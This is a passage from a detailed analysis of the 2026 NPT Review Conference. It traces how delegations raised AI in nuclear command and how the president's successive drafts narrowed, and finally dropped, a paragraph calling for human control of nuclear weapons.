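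Many of these delegations only warned of the risks, usually that AI could cause a misunderstanding or an escalation. Malta said that combining AI-enabled command systems with hypersonic missiles had raised the risk of catastrophe, both by miscalculation and by intent. Thailand spoke of an "unintended, automated escalation" and called it an unacceptable gamble for humanity. It had said much the same at the 2025 preparatory session, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. Brazil had argued at that session that AI in nuclear command makes nuclear use more likely, but WILPF does not list it among the states that raised the subject in 2026.

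Other delegations made specific requests. The table compares these with Guterres's and with the closest item in *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a working paper by the twelve-state Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. Where a speaker did not say who should act, the last column gives whoever the request seemed to be addressed to.

| Proposer | Measure | Who would act |
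|---|---|---|
| Guterres | Deal with new technologies; never cede human control over nuclear use | The NPT, so in practice its parties |
| Mexico | Urgently address the risks where nuclear weapons meet new technologies; keep people in control while the weapons exist | All states |
| Sri Lanka | Meaningful human control at all times, including over command, control and communications | States with nuclear weapons (implied) |
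| Guyana | Human control and oversight | States with nuclear weapons (implied) |
| Non-Aligned Movement and African Group | Full and effective human control until total elimination | States with nuclear weapons (implied) |
| Arab Group | Full human control of nuclear arsenals until total elimination | States with nuclear weapons (implied) |
| Parties and signatories of the prohibition treaty | Full human control and oversight over the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons and their delivery systems | States with nuclear weapons |
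| Kenya | Inclusive and transparent multilateral dialogue on governing the technologies | All states |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative | Further work on reducing vulnerabilities related to new technologies and cyber capacities | Not specified; nuclear-weapon States bear a special responsibility for risk reduction |

Nearly all the members of the Non-Aligned Movement are parties to the NPT, so the call for human control formally had majority support at the conference before anyone circulated a draft. That support is weaker than a majority implies, because a bloc's statement covers dozens of subjects and a member can accept a sentence without caring much about it. The 19 states that used their own speaking time on emerging technologies are a better measure of how many governments considered the matter important, though some other governments may have felt that their bloc had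 already spoken for them.

The requests are similar but would commit governments to different things. Mexico, the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group wanted control over the weapons. Sri Lanka and the supporters of the prohibition treaty extended it to command, control and communications, including the warning systems and computer networks that the December resolution also covered. The commitment also depends on the adjective. The term "meaningful" human control comes from the long-running talks on autonomous weapons, where its supporters generally mean that a person must have enough information and time to make a real judgement. An officer who approves a computer's warning in four seconds has formal control, but it would be hard to call it meaningful. "Full" control, taken literally, would rule out a good deal of automation used in nuclear command for decades. WILPF's summary gives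 no definitions for any of this wording.

WILPF mentions no delegation that asked for a new binding rule. Kenya wanted the technologies governed in accordance with international law, but proposed doing so through dialogue. The chair of the 2025 preparatory session had gone further, asking the parties to take account of the need for a legal instrument. States that favour such an instrument may have decided that a conference run by consensus was the wrong place to ask for one.

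Three of the groups and Mexico called for human control for as long as nuclear weapons exist, with phrases such as "until their total elimination". Guterres also referred to elimination. These references address an objection that many non-nuclear states have to risk reduction of any kind, which is that parties who agree on how to operate nuclear weapons safely may seem to accept that states will keep them. In the same debate, Rwanda asked whether states were managing nuclear risks or normalising them, and Colombia, Nigeria, Portugal and Sri Lanka were among those who insisted that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament. For these governments, a call for human control that did not mention elimination would be a concession to the nuclear-weapon States.

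### What the five nuclear-weapon States talked about

All five had things to say about nuclear risk, but in WILPF's account none of them connected it with AI.

France said it would focus on reducing strategic risks in the next round of the P5 process, the regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon States. Britain supported that process. The United States said it had given Russia and China detailed proposals on risk reduction, transparency and nuclear testing, and that both had "shown some willingness to engage". Russia said it was open to a dialogue on stabilising the strategic situation if the conditions were right, and wanted France and Britain to join any multilateral arms control. China called for a treaty or political statement committing the five not to use nuclear weapons first against one another.

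WILPF introduces its list of concerned delegations with the word "including", so the list could omit a passing remark by one of the five nuclear-weapon States. But WILPF is a campaigning group that follows those States closely, and it would probably have noted a new pledge, particularly one from Russia, which had never made one. It is harder to be sure that France, Britain or the United States did not repeat the 2022 formula in a long speech, because they had repeated it in the General Assembly only six months earlier.

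If the five nuclear-weapon states did stay silent on AI, they may have had several reasons. The three Western governments may have considered the matter settled by their existing pledge. China had complained in October that the General Assembly's text touched on sensitive matters of nuclear command, so it had little reason to raise the subject. Each of the five also had a more pressing dispute. The United States and China spent part of the debate accusing each other of bad faith about arms control. The Americans said they were "confused" by the difference between China's words and actions, and the Chinese called the American offer of talks political posturing. Given these disputes, a joint statement on AI like the one in Lima would have been surprising.

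The P5 process is also the obvious place for the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss AI privately and explain to one another how their warning systems work. But non-nuclear states have no seat there, and France's promise to discuss strategic risks did not commit anyone to put AI on the agenda.

### Working papers

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, had listed at least 71 working papers by 21 May. None of the first fifteen, which states and groups submitted between late February and 10 March, has AI or emerging technologies in its title. They deal with subjects such as fissile material, naval reactors, reporting and cancer treatment. The European Union submitted four of them, on transparency, the test ban, a fissile material treaty and cancer centres in southern Africa, and Britain submitted papers on peaceful cooperation and nuclear regulation.

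The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's paper of 25 March shows how little a mixed group of states could agree to say about AI and other emerging technologies. The Initiative's twelve members are Australia, Canada, Chile, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They proposed 97 paragraphs of language on all three pillars and did not mention AI or human control. The closest reference is the eighth of eleven risk reduction measures listed, "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities".

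This request differs from a call for human control. A state could protect its command network against hackers, test its software thoroughly and clean its training data, all of which reduce vulnerabilities, while handing more of the work to machines. It could also keep an officer at every step of a network that an intruder can easily enter. The item covers enemy interference with the technology, but it probably does not cover the danger that a leader trusts a well-protected system too much.

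The twelve also used weak wording, proposing that the conference "encourage further work" towards practical measures and recognise that the eleven items were relevant to that work. Elsewhere in the paper they were much firmer. They called on the nuclear-weapon States to agree on tangible risk reduction measures, review their doctrines and make them public, and report on all this to the preparatory committee in 2028, so that the 2030 review conference could take stock. Those demands don't include the item on new technologies, so a nuclear-weapon State would have to report on risk reduction in general but could leave out AI.

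The most significant signatory is Mexico, which had led the General Assembly's resolution. Seven of its partners in the Initiative depend on American nuclear protection, including Japan, which had abstained on that resolution. The paper may therefore go only as far as American allies were willing to go. Its wording may also be left over from earlier papers. The twelve wrote that their recommendations were largely based on working papers from earlier years, and the phrase about disruptive technologies reads like language from before the current debate about AI. Both explanations could be true, because governments that wanted to update the phrase would still have had to agree on a replacement.

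Other items on the list could do more about AI than the one on technology. The members included de-alerting, which means taking nuclear forces off the high readiness that lets a state launch them within minutes. A leader who cannot launch at once, and does not need to, has less reason to want a machine's instant assessment and more time to question it. The list also includes crisis-proof communication lines, which one government could use to ask another about a suspicious radar track before acting on it, and efforts to reduce the entanglement of nuclear and conventional weapons, which would leave warning systems with fewer ambiguous events to interpret. In the general debate, Nigeria also supported better crisis communication, de-alerting and no-first-use policies. None of these measures requires an agreed definition of human control. However, de-alerting would require a substantial change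 in how American and Russian forces operate, which may explain why non-nuclear states have proposed it for decades without success.

The Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament, a group of non-nuclear states that promotes practical steps towards disarmament, submitted the paper that dealt most directly with the subject. WILPF identifies it as working paper 34, on emerging technologies, which the group referred to in the debate. The group had also submitted *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament* (2025) to the 2025 preparatory session. Its full title also covers arms control, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, and fourteen states sponsored it. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands belong to both groups, so some of the allies missing from WILPF's list of national speakers did take up the issue through a collective paper. Argentina sponsored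 the earlier paper in April 2025 but was one of the nine states that voted against the General Assembly's resolution that December, so its willingness to study emerging technologies evidently did not extend to supporting a demand on nuclear command.

Two other papers dealt with nuclear risk more generally. On 4 March several states submitted "Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict", which UNODA lists as number 12. The International Committee of the Red Cross told the conference that reducing the risk of nuclear use is a humanitarian imperative and referred delegates to its own paper.

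WILPF's passage on technology does not mention the New Agenda Coalition, six states that have pressed for disarmament since 1998. The coalition mainly proposed that the nuclear-weapon States report in a standard format and then answer questions from the other parties. Ireland and New Zealand, both members, developed a similar idea with Switzerland in working paper number 7. Question sessions could matter for this subject even if no text mentioned AI, because any government could ask France or the United States which actions they count as "critical" under the 2022 pledge. The three Western powers' votes in December suggest that they would not have welcomed the question.

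States could also draw on older language that committed them only to talk. The European Leadership Network points out that the unadopted final document of 2022 called for intensifying regular dialogue on what emerging technologies mean for nuclear risk.

### AI as a tool for inspectors

A few governments and researchers thought the conference was considering only one side of the technology. The European Leadership Network complains that the attention to nuclear command overshadows the role emerging technologies already play in civilian nuclear infrastructure. It counts the Stockholm Initiative's paper among the few attempts to broaden the discussion beyond risk.

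In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) suggested that the parties discuss the benefits of AI for IAEA safeguards, where they disagree less, before they turn to weapons. Inspectors must search long surveillance recordings, satellite images and accounting records for the few items that do not fit a state's declarations. Software can sort this material and mark what deserves a closer look. An inspector then decides whether an anomaly means anything, so the work raises the question of human control in a setting where a mistake leads to a wasted visit or a diplomatic complaint.

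The proposal has a weakness as a first step toward addressing AI in nuclear command, because the treaty requires only the non-nuclear-weapon States to accept safeguards. If the conference had started with AI in safeguards, it would first have improved surveillance of states without nuclear weapons and left the command systems of the five nuclear-weapon States for later. States that already consider the treaty's bargain unequal could fairly object. Better inspection software also wouldn't give a president more time to judge a warning.

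AI tools could be used to verify disarmament by the nuclear-weapon States, for example by checking that they have dismantled the warheads they say they have. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative welcomed a new UN group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification, which the General Assembly had created the same day it adopted the AI resolution. The initiative's twelve members asked for more conceptual and practical work on verification and for cooperation between states with and without nuclear weapons. They also wrote that safeguards should evolve when necessary. They did not suggest using AI for either verification or safeguards, although the General Assembly had called for research on doing so.

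Researchers had more opportunity to discuss the subject at side events, outside the formal meetings. These events let experts speak to diplomats but produce no text for delegates to accept or reject. Princeton University held one on emerging technologies on 5 May, the day before Viet's zero draft. Open Nuclear Network, which works on nuclear risk reduction, reports that its staff contributed to partners' events on the same theme and that it held its own sessions on North Korea and on disinformation about nuclear matters.

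### Quantum computing

Guterres had mentioned quantum computing alongside AI, but nobody else seems to have done so. WILPF's passage on emerging technologies attributes no remark about quantum technology to any delegation. The phrase "emerging technologies" in the Stockholm Initiative's paper is broad enough to include it. So is "potentially disruptive new technologies" in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's paper, but that group's twelve members did not single out quantum technology.

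The difference probably reflects what diplomats could ask for. On AI, they could use an existing, easily understood sentence that four of the five nuclear-weapon States had already accepted in some form. There was no equivalent for quantum computing, where the main defence is new encryption that each government adopts alone and in secret. A state could hardly give others a verifiable promise that its launch orders were safe from decryption, and it would not want to admit that they weren't. Quantum sensing was still too speculative for delegates to propose anything specific.

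## The human control paragraph in the drafts of 6, 13 and 17 May

Do Hung Viet, the conference president, included a paragraph on human control in his first draft and kept it through two rewrites. The parties would have called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times under his text of 6 May. On 13 May he added AI by name but narrowed the call to human control over decisions to employ the weapons. On 17 May he made the call sound firmer and cut the examples of risk. Delegates discussed the first two versions partly in public. They did not reach the paragraph in the third version at an open meeting because they were still on the preamble when the conference went into private session on 19 May.

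### Paragraph 61 of the zero draft

Viet circulated the zero draft ten days into the conference. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that delegates in 2022 had no comparable text until the final week. The draft was 13 pages long, with 16 preamble paragraphs followed by 91 numbered ones. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) calls the style economical and suggests that Viet was trying to avoid wording that would start arguments about current wars.

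Paragraph 61, in the section on Article VI, dealt with human control. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, an unsigned, machine-made comparison of the zero draft with Rev.1, reproduces the paragraph in full. The comparison may contain mistakes, but a United Nations press release quotes the same words on the risks of technology, and the Arms Control Association repeats the words on human control.

In the first of the paragraph's four sentences, the conference would have noted concern about "recent developments with far reaching implications", without saying who was concerned or what the developments were. It would then have called for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times", pending their total elimination. It would also have called for transparent, evidence-based discussions among the parties to build confidence on the subject. Last, it would have asked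 the parties to work towards agreed measures against the risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies. Viet did not mention AI, but he gave two examples of these risks: the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces, and interference in communications and command and control.

Taken literally, the wording on control covered warheads in storage, missiles in their silos and weapons already in flight, as well as the decision to fire. Viet thus went beyond the Lima statement. He stayed close to what Mexico, the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group had requested in the general debate, and he kept the reference to elimination that mattered to them. But the sentence on control did not mention nuclear command, control and communications, over which the General Assembly had called for human control in December. The paragraph mentioned command and control only later, as something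 an enemy might interfere with.

Viet also left out two proposals that the nuclear-weapon States had never accepted. The General Assembly had urged them to publish their policies on human control, and the chair of the 2025 preparatory session had wanted the parties to take account of the need for a legal instrument. The zero draft instead offered discussions that had to be based on evidence. This condition could help either side, because a nuclear-weapon State could ask for proof that AI makes its forces more dangerous, and a non-nuclear-weapon State could ask for proof that people really are in control. All the parties could take part in the discussions, unlike in the P5 process.

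Paragraph 61 of the draft called for human control but did not identify who should maintain it. In the three paragraphs just before it, Viet had the conference call on the nuclear-weapon States to make every effort to prevent any use of their weapons, to agree on measures against miscalculation and accident, and to declare that they would not use nuclear weapons first. Read generously, paragraph 61 covers every state that has nuclear weapons, including the four that the NPT does not bind, but it also allows each government to assume that the call is meant for others.

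### The first reading

Delegates reviewed the zero draft in the three Main Committees until about 13 May. Many states supported the call for human control, according to the Arms Control Association. Several nevertheless said the draft did not sufficiently address the threats from integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. They also wanted more on how emerging technology affects relations between nuclear rivals, especially in a crisis. Several states asked for language requiring the nuclear-weapon States to ensure effective human control over decisions on nuclear use.

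The association does not name any of these states. The most likely candidates are those that had made similar requests in the general debate, such as Sri Lanka, Mexico and the supporters of the prohibition treaty, but this is a guess.

The two requests would have changed the paragraph differently. Governments worried about AI in command systems wanted the conference to consider more of the technology involved, including the warning software that shapes what a leader believes. Those that wanted a duty on the nuclear-weapon States would have made particular governments responsible, but, at least in the association's paraphrase, only for decisions on use, which is narrower than control over the weapons themselves. A narrow duty can still be more useful than a broad call, because other states can ask a particular government, such as France or Russia, whether it is complying.

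Neither the association nor Reaching Critical Will, whose staff also followed the open meetings, reports an objection to the paragraph at this stage. Both report many objections to other parts of the draft. The United States called several elements of the four paragraphs on nuclear testing "problematic", and it joined several NATO allies in resisting any expression of concern about nuclear sharing (the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries). Some nuclear-weapon States wanted the conference to acknowledge that international tension makes disarmament harder. *Ripping Out the Roots of the Atomic Bomb* (2026), Reaching Critical Will's editorial of 13 May, lists the main disputes over disarmament as nuclear sharing, testing, the relation between disarmament and security, humanitarian consequences and the prohibition treaty. AI is not on the list, though the editors say it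 is incomplete.

This silence is weak evidence that governments were content. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The 2026 NPT Review Conference* that each Main Committee had a subsidiary body for private discussions. The disarmament committee's subsidiary body dealt with Article VI and preventing nuclear war, so it was the natural place to negotiate over human control. Delegations also met privately with the committee chairs and Viet. A government that disliked paragraph 61 could object in these private meetings without publicly opposing human control.

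### Rev.1 moves from weapons to decisions

Viet circulated Rev.1 on the evening of 13 May and told delegates that it was "our best chance for consensus". The text had grown by a page. The paragraph on human control, now number 60, differed from the zero draft in several ways.

The largest change was that the conference would now have called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons" instead of control over the weapons themselves. This phrase seems to combine two earlier promises. "Control and involvement" comes from the 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which also used the military term "employment" for nuclear use. The restriction to decisions comes from the Lima promise. The awkward grammar also suggests that the phrase was combined, since people don't normally speak of involvement "over" a decision.

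Rev.1 left out the steps before and after the decision, which the 2022 pledge covers, so the three governments would have endorsed less in New York than they had already promised on their own. China would have endorsed roughly what it had accepted in Lima. The word "involvement" added little, because a person who controls a decision is involved in it. The change disappointed the states that had wanted the sentence to cover command systems, although the plural "decisions" left them some room to argue that the sentence covered more than the final order.

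Viet may have thought he was compromising with the non-nuclear states. Those that wanted to place a duty on the nuclear-weapon States had also spoken of decisions on use. He included the reference to those decisions but not the duty, and the call for human control was still not addressed to any state.

The sentence mentioned the nuclear-weapon States only to welcome their "statements made to this effect". This suited the governments that had made such statements, because the parties would have been approving each promise in the form its government had chosen. It also suited Russia better than the chair's 2025 wording, because it did not imply that all five States had made a statement. Still, anyone who asked which statements the conference was welcoming would notice that Russia had not made one.

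Non-nuclear states also gained from the welcome, because a government can drop a promise it made alone more easily than one that a treaty's members have welcomed together. How much more easily depends on what else the members say about the promise. In the same draft's section on security assurances, Viet recalled the nuclear-weapon States' unilateral promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, and the conference would have reaffirmed the importance of "full adherence" to them. Paragraph 60 contained no similar statement about adherence.

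AI now appeared by name. In the last sentence of the paragraph, the parties would have looked for measures against the risks of emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence". The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes the addition to the several states that had pressed for stronger and more specific language. It was a real gain for them. Diplomats who wanted to put AI on the agenda of a later NPT meeting could have pointed to those words, whereas "emerging technologies" alone might mean almost anything. (Elsewhere in the same document, "emerging nuclear technologies" refers to new kinds of reactor.)

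These states gained less than they might have because of where Viet put the reference to AI. They had complained about AI inside nuclear command systems, but Viet added it to a sentence whose examples were still entanglement and interference. AI can make both worse, but neither describes a government handing its own warning or planning work to software. The sentence on human control did not mention AI. A reader could therefore accept the whole paragraph without agreeing that AI threatens human control of nuclear weapons, the concern that had led most states to raise the subject.

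In Rev.1 Viet narrowed the human control paragraph but did not make it more tentative, though he weakened other parts of the disarmament section. He added "without prejudice to national security" to the preceding list of risk reduction measures, which included longer decision times and lower levels of alert, but added no such exception to paragraph 60. He also weakened some verbs elsewhere. For example, the conference would now only have "encouraged" states to dismantle plants that make material for weapons, where the zero draft had "called on" them to do so. It would still have called for human control.

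### The public debate on Rev.1

Delegations commented on Rev.1 on 14 and 15 May. Some offered compromises, but the Arms Control Association says that many repeated positions they knew others could not accept, and that a few used the word "unacceptable". Its report shows who objected to the paragraphs around number 60:

- China opposed a call for the five nuclear-weapon States to bring future arms control into a multilateral framework, which resembled an American proposal.
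- France and Russia objected to the added urgency about disarmament, on the grounds that it ignored the strategic situation.
- The United States and Russia opposed the call to renounce the first use of nuclear weapons.
- Russia found the phrase "norm against nuclear testing" too abstract.
- France said that it could not accept references to the prohibition treaty or to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear use.

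The association mentions no objection to the paragraph on human control. It was following many issues and could have left out a brief remark, but it did note smaller disputes, such as the one over the word "norm". The narrower wording may have removed the reason for a public dispute, since it called for nothing new from four of the five nuclear-weapon States. Or the governments that disliked the paragraph may have judged that it would be dropped even if they didn't object. The association expected Viet to drop entire paragraphs if he could not find wording that everyone accepted.

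Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing on 14 May, the first day of comments on Rev.1, and missed a further chance to strengthen the paragraph. If they had repeated the Lima sentence, delegates could have cited a new promise by the presidents of the two countries quarrelling in New York. The association reports that the meeting made no progress on the nuclear issues under discussion at the conference. Trump told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "denuclearization" and that he had received a very positive response, but he would not say that anyone had made a commitment.

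The three Main Committees finished on Friday 15 May without agreeing on recommendations. Each adopted a report on procedure and left the substance to Viet and the full conference. Elbahtimy reports that the chair of the disarmament committee still thought a successful outcome was possible.

### Rev.2 adds adjectives and cuts examples

Viet sent out Rev.2 on the evening of Sunday 17 May. It was slightly longer again, with 19 paragraphs of preamble and 93 after it. The paragraph on human control moved from number 60 to number 59, evidently because Viet had deleted the call to renounce first use just before it. A reader of Elbahtimy's newsletter pointed out that deletion, which the Arms Control Association had predicted. Both paragraphs dealt with how nuclear-weapon States might come to use their weapons. Viet removed the one that the United States and Russia had openly opposed and kept the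 one on human control, so he probably still thought he could get agreement on it.

*One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) quotes the new version as calling for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". The phrase follows the word order of Rev.1, so Viet was building on that text rather than the zero draft. Elbahtimy describes the language as concerning control over "nuclear weapon systems", but those are his own words, and he does not report that Viet had widened the scope again.

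The Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group had used the phrase "full and effective" in the general debate, so Viet could tell some 120 countries that he had adopted their phrase. The concession was smaller than it looked, because the two groups had wanted the control itself to be full and effective, while Rev.2 applied the phrase to the maintenance of control. A state can fully maintain loose control. Few delegates would have insisted on this distinction, but lawyers from a nuclear-weapon State might have.

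Viet also removed the examples of risk. The parties would still have looked for ways to reduce the risks of AI, but the paragraph no longer mentioned entanglement or interference with communications and command and control. Those examples had contained its only reference to nuclear command. Several states had asked for more on AI in command systems after reading the zero draft eleven days earlier.

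The cut would have suited several nuclear-weapon States. China had already objected to discussing nuclear command in the General Assembly, and any government whose nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or missiles could expect questions about entanglement. Viet gave no public reason for it. He may simply have wanted a shorter paragraph, and the examples had never fitted well after the text on AI.

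In the last addition, Viet acknowledged the benefits of technology for disarmament and non-proliferation. This partly answered the complaint that the three Western powers and Japan had made about the General Assembly's resolution. Non-nuclear states could readily accept benefits of this kind, such as help with safeguards and verification. Viet did not credit AI with making nuclear forces safer, the benefit a nuclear planner would be more likely to have in mind.

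| | Zero draft, paragraph 61 | Rev.1, paragraph 60 | Rev.2, paragraph 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must control | Nuclear weapons | Decisions to employ nuclear weapons | No reported change |
| Kind of control | Effective, at all times | Effective, at all times, with "involvement" | "Full and effective" maintenance, at all times |
| Nuclear-weapon States' own promises | Not mentioned | Welcomed | No reported change |
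| AI | Not named | Named as the main emerging technology | Still included |
| Examples of risk | Entanglement; interference in communications and command and control | The same | None |
| Benefits of technology | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | For disarmament and non-proliferation |

Between 6 and 17 May, the non-nuclear states gained an explicit mention of the technology and a stronger adjective. The nuclear-weapon States gained a narrower scope for human control, approval of their existing statements, and the removal of command systems from the text. The trade favoured the nuclear-weapon States, because their gains would have determined which questions other governments could ask them. In return, the paragraph became one that four of the five could accept without changing their policies. Probably no other kind of paragraph could have won consensus, and it would still have been the first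 call for human control that all the parties had agreed to.

### From open plenary to private talks

Viet tried to negotiate Rev.2 in public. At the morning session on Monday 18 May, he proposed that delegates go through it in order, starting with the preamble. He said he would not convene the Drafting Committee because nobody had been nominated to chair it. National speakers had five minutes each before the microphone cut out.

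The machine-made transcript published by the United Nations (2026) shows how slowly this went. The opening paragraph described the NPT as the cornerstone of the global nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime. Russia asked to restore the zero draft's wording, arguing that the treaty had created a regime for non-proliferation but none for disarmament. China agreed and proposed adding "development" at the end. South Africa and Mexico defended the text as it stood, and the Philippines also preferred it but liked China's addition.

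China's other remarks that morning bear more directly on paragraph 59. Its delegate was still waiting for instructions from Beijing and offered only preliminary comments. He called the draft generally balanced but some distance from consensus, and said agreement seemed to require everyone to "make deletions from the new text" and set disputes aside. He did not say which paragraphs should go. A paragraph on AI that China had found uncomfortable in another forum was an obvious candidate, though so were many others.

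The United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon session begins with paragraph 12 of the preamble, and the delegates did not finish the preamble that day. Reaching Critical Will's *The Arts of Transparency and Compromise* (2026), published on 19 May, could cover the discussion only up to paragraph 14, dozens of paragraphs before the one on human control.

On Tuesday 19 May some parties asked for the meeting to be closed, and Viet moved the talks into private session. Reaching Critical Will does not say who asked. Elbahtimy attributes the move to the previous day's deadlock, and both accounts can be right. He thinks discussing each paragraph in turn stops governments from trading one against another, which they need to do because they care intensely about a few subjects and much less about the rest. The closure shut out campaigners and representatives of international and regional organizations,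 and the UN stopped broadcasting.

Because of the closure, outsiders do not know who spoke about paragraph 59 in the two days before 21 May, when Viet's next draft dropped the call for human control. Nor do they know whether anyone proposed softer wording or how hard supporters of the call fought for it. The Non-Aligned Movement, for example, may have defended human control to the end or given it up for something it valued more, such as language on disarmament or the Middle East. The evidence on Rev.1 and Rev.2 is also incomplete, because the states that shaped those drafts did some of their work in earlier private meetings and in written comments to Viet.

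### What Russia objected to

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, makes the clearest claim about opposition to the paragraph. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, published three days after the conference ended, Rauf (2026) writes that Russia alone had opposed the earlier drafts' language on AI in nuclear command and control, and that it blocked such language by insisting on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless".

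Rauf was well placed to hear this, since he was circulating his comparison of the last drafts to diplomats in Vienna. But he does not quote a Russian statement, say at which meeting Russia objected, or give its reasons. He also implies that the AI language was first dropped in the final draft of 22 May, when it was already missing from the 21 May draft. This small mistake suggests that he was not following the paragraph closely.

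The drafts only partly fit his account. Viet added AI by name on 13 May and kept it on 17 May, so if Russia was trying to keep AI out, it had not yet succeeded. The 17 May draft no longer included the words "command and control", which is consistent with Russian pressure, but other nuclear-weapon States also had reasons to want them removed.

Russia's public remarks neither confirm nor contradict Rauf. On 18 May its delegate said that Rev.2 would help the conference make progress and accepted two of the three paragraphs then under discussion. He did not mention AI, but Viet had asked for comments only on the start of the preamble. The Arms Control Association records Russian objections to several paragraphs of Rev.1, but the one on human control is not among them.

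Russia still probably objected. It had voted against the General Assembly's resolution, and welcoming other governments' statements would have drawn attention to its own lack of one. Russia may also have disliked wording in the paragraph unrelated to AI. According to Rauf, it objected to the phrase "total elimination" and wanted "ultimate and complete elimination", which sounds more distant. The call for human control began with "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in both the zero draft and Rev.1.

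It is harder to believe that Russia alone opposed the paragraph, since none of the other four nuclear-weapon States had supported that resolution either. Elbahtimy writes of objections from "states", in the plural, that were reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI, but he does not name them. Under consensus, one open objection is enough to block a text, so a government that knows Russia will object does not need to speak. Rauf may therefore be right that only Russia spoke against the paragraph, even if other nuclear-weapon States were glad to see it weakened.

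## How human control left the text and the conference ended without agreement

Viet dropped the call for human control and every mention of AI from the draft he circulated in the night before Thursday 21 May. On the subject, he kept only the phrase "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". The phrase was still in Rev.4, the last draft, a day later. Viet never put that draft to a decision, because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran.

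### Rev.3 of 21 May

Rev.3 was about half as long as the text it replaced. Elbahtimy counts 45 operative paragraphs, down from 93 in Rev.2, and 7 in the preamble, down from 19. Viet merged overlapping themes and deleted long lists of conventions and initiatives. The earlier drafts read like a declaration of principles, but in Rev.3 the parties would "decide to" do a series of things. The new wording sounded firmer than it was, because many of the verbs that followed were as mild as before. *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (soldierofthepen, 2026), a blog post that sets the drafts side by side, reproduces a paragraph on inspections in which the parties would have decided to recall one thing, note another and encourage a third.

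Viet cut most of the detail on nuclear risk in Rev.3. Rev.2 would have urged the five nuclear-weapon States to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, such as the lowest feasible levels of alert and agreements to notify one another and exchange data. Rev.3 would only have called on them to "explore voluntary measures", and noted that no measure suits every case. It also dropped human control and the search for ways to reduce the risks of AI, and replaced them with the nine-word phrase as one entry in a list of topics.

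In return, the non-nuclear states got a proposal from Viet that the five nuclear-weapon States take turns discussing their national reports in a plenary session at each review conference. The UN disarmament office would collect questions from other parties in advance. Elbahtimy calls the proposal the most concrete element of the draft. It could also have helped supporters of human control, since any government could have asked France or the United States how it keeps people in charge of warning and launch.

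Presenting the draft on Thursday morning, Viet called it his best effort but far from perfect. According to UN Transcripts (2026), he asked delegates to stop looking for ways to improve each paragraph and to object only to what they "absolutely cannot accept". He would not read through the text with them again, but he remained available for private consultations. A government that wanted the reference to human control restored would have had to tell him that it could not accept the document otherwise, risking the first agreed outcome since 2010 over one sentence. There is no published account of any government doing this.

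### What Viet kept in Rev.4

Viet circulated Rev.4, which Elbahtimy and Rauf call CRP.4, around midnight at the start of the last day. It was eight pages long, down from 13 in the zero draft. According to the United Nations, the topics he kept included confidence-building measures, crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and the discussions on emerging technologies.

Rauf therefore overstates the loss when he writes that the language on AI in nuclear command was "dropped entirely". He is right about AI and human control, but his wording would lead a reader to conclude that the final draft contained nothing on new technology, when it contained a little.

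The phrase would not have obliged anyone to do anything specific. The list seems to belong to the call on the nuclear-weapon States to explore voluntary measures, so a government could have satisfied that call by considering such discussions and deciding against them. The five could also have held any discussions in private without reporting to the other parties, whereas the zero draft had proposed transparent discussions among all the parties. They could have chosen which technology to discuss, because Viet no longer named one.

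Viet also broadened the reference to technology's benefits. In Rev.2 he had acknowledged benefits for disarmament and non-proliferation, but the last two drafts did not limit them to those areas, so a military planner could have counted faster missile warning among them. This wording was closer to what France, the United Kingdom and the United States had wanted from the General Assembly's resolution.

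If the parties had adopted the phrase, a delegate at the next preparatory session in 2028 could have asked the five nuclear-weapon States whether they had held the discussions. That would have been a modest gain, and some supporters of human control distrusted the part of the text that contained the phrase. The early drafts had treated risk reduction as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, but the last one used the term "strategic risk reduction". *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the New Agenda Coalition opposed the new term, fearing it would let the nuclear-weapon States attach more conditions to disarmament. Mexico, which had led the General Assembly's resolution on AI, belongs to that coalition.

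Viet also weakened the question sessions overnight. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) says that the five would now have presented their reports only in the next review cycle, in a "private plenary", and that Viet had removed the requirement for an interactive discussion. Nobody defined a private plenary, but it probably meant a meeting without campaigners or international organizations. A government could still have asked about human control, though perhaps only once and not in public.

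### Why Viet removed human control

Viet gave no public reason for the deletion, and delegates had been discussing Rev.2 behind closed doors since 19 May. Some people who followed the conference attribute the deletion to Russia, others to all five nuclear-weapon States or to the general shortening of the text.

Sethi and Samudra give some support to Rauf's claim that Russia alone had opposed the AI language. They write that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary and that it was then removed. They don't quote the Russian delegate or say when he objected. They and Rauf both draw on Reaching Critical Will's coverage elsewhere in their articles, so both accounts may come from a single report. Still, the objection fits Russia's long-standing argument that existing law is enough.

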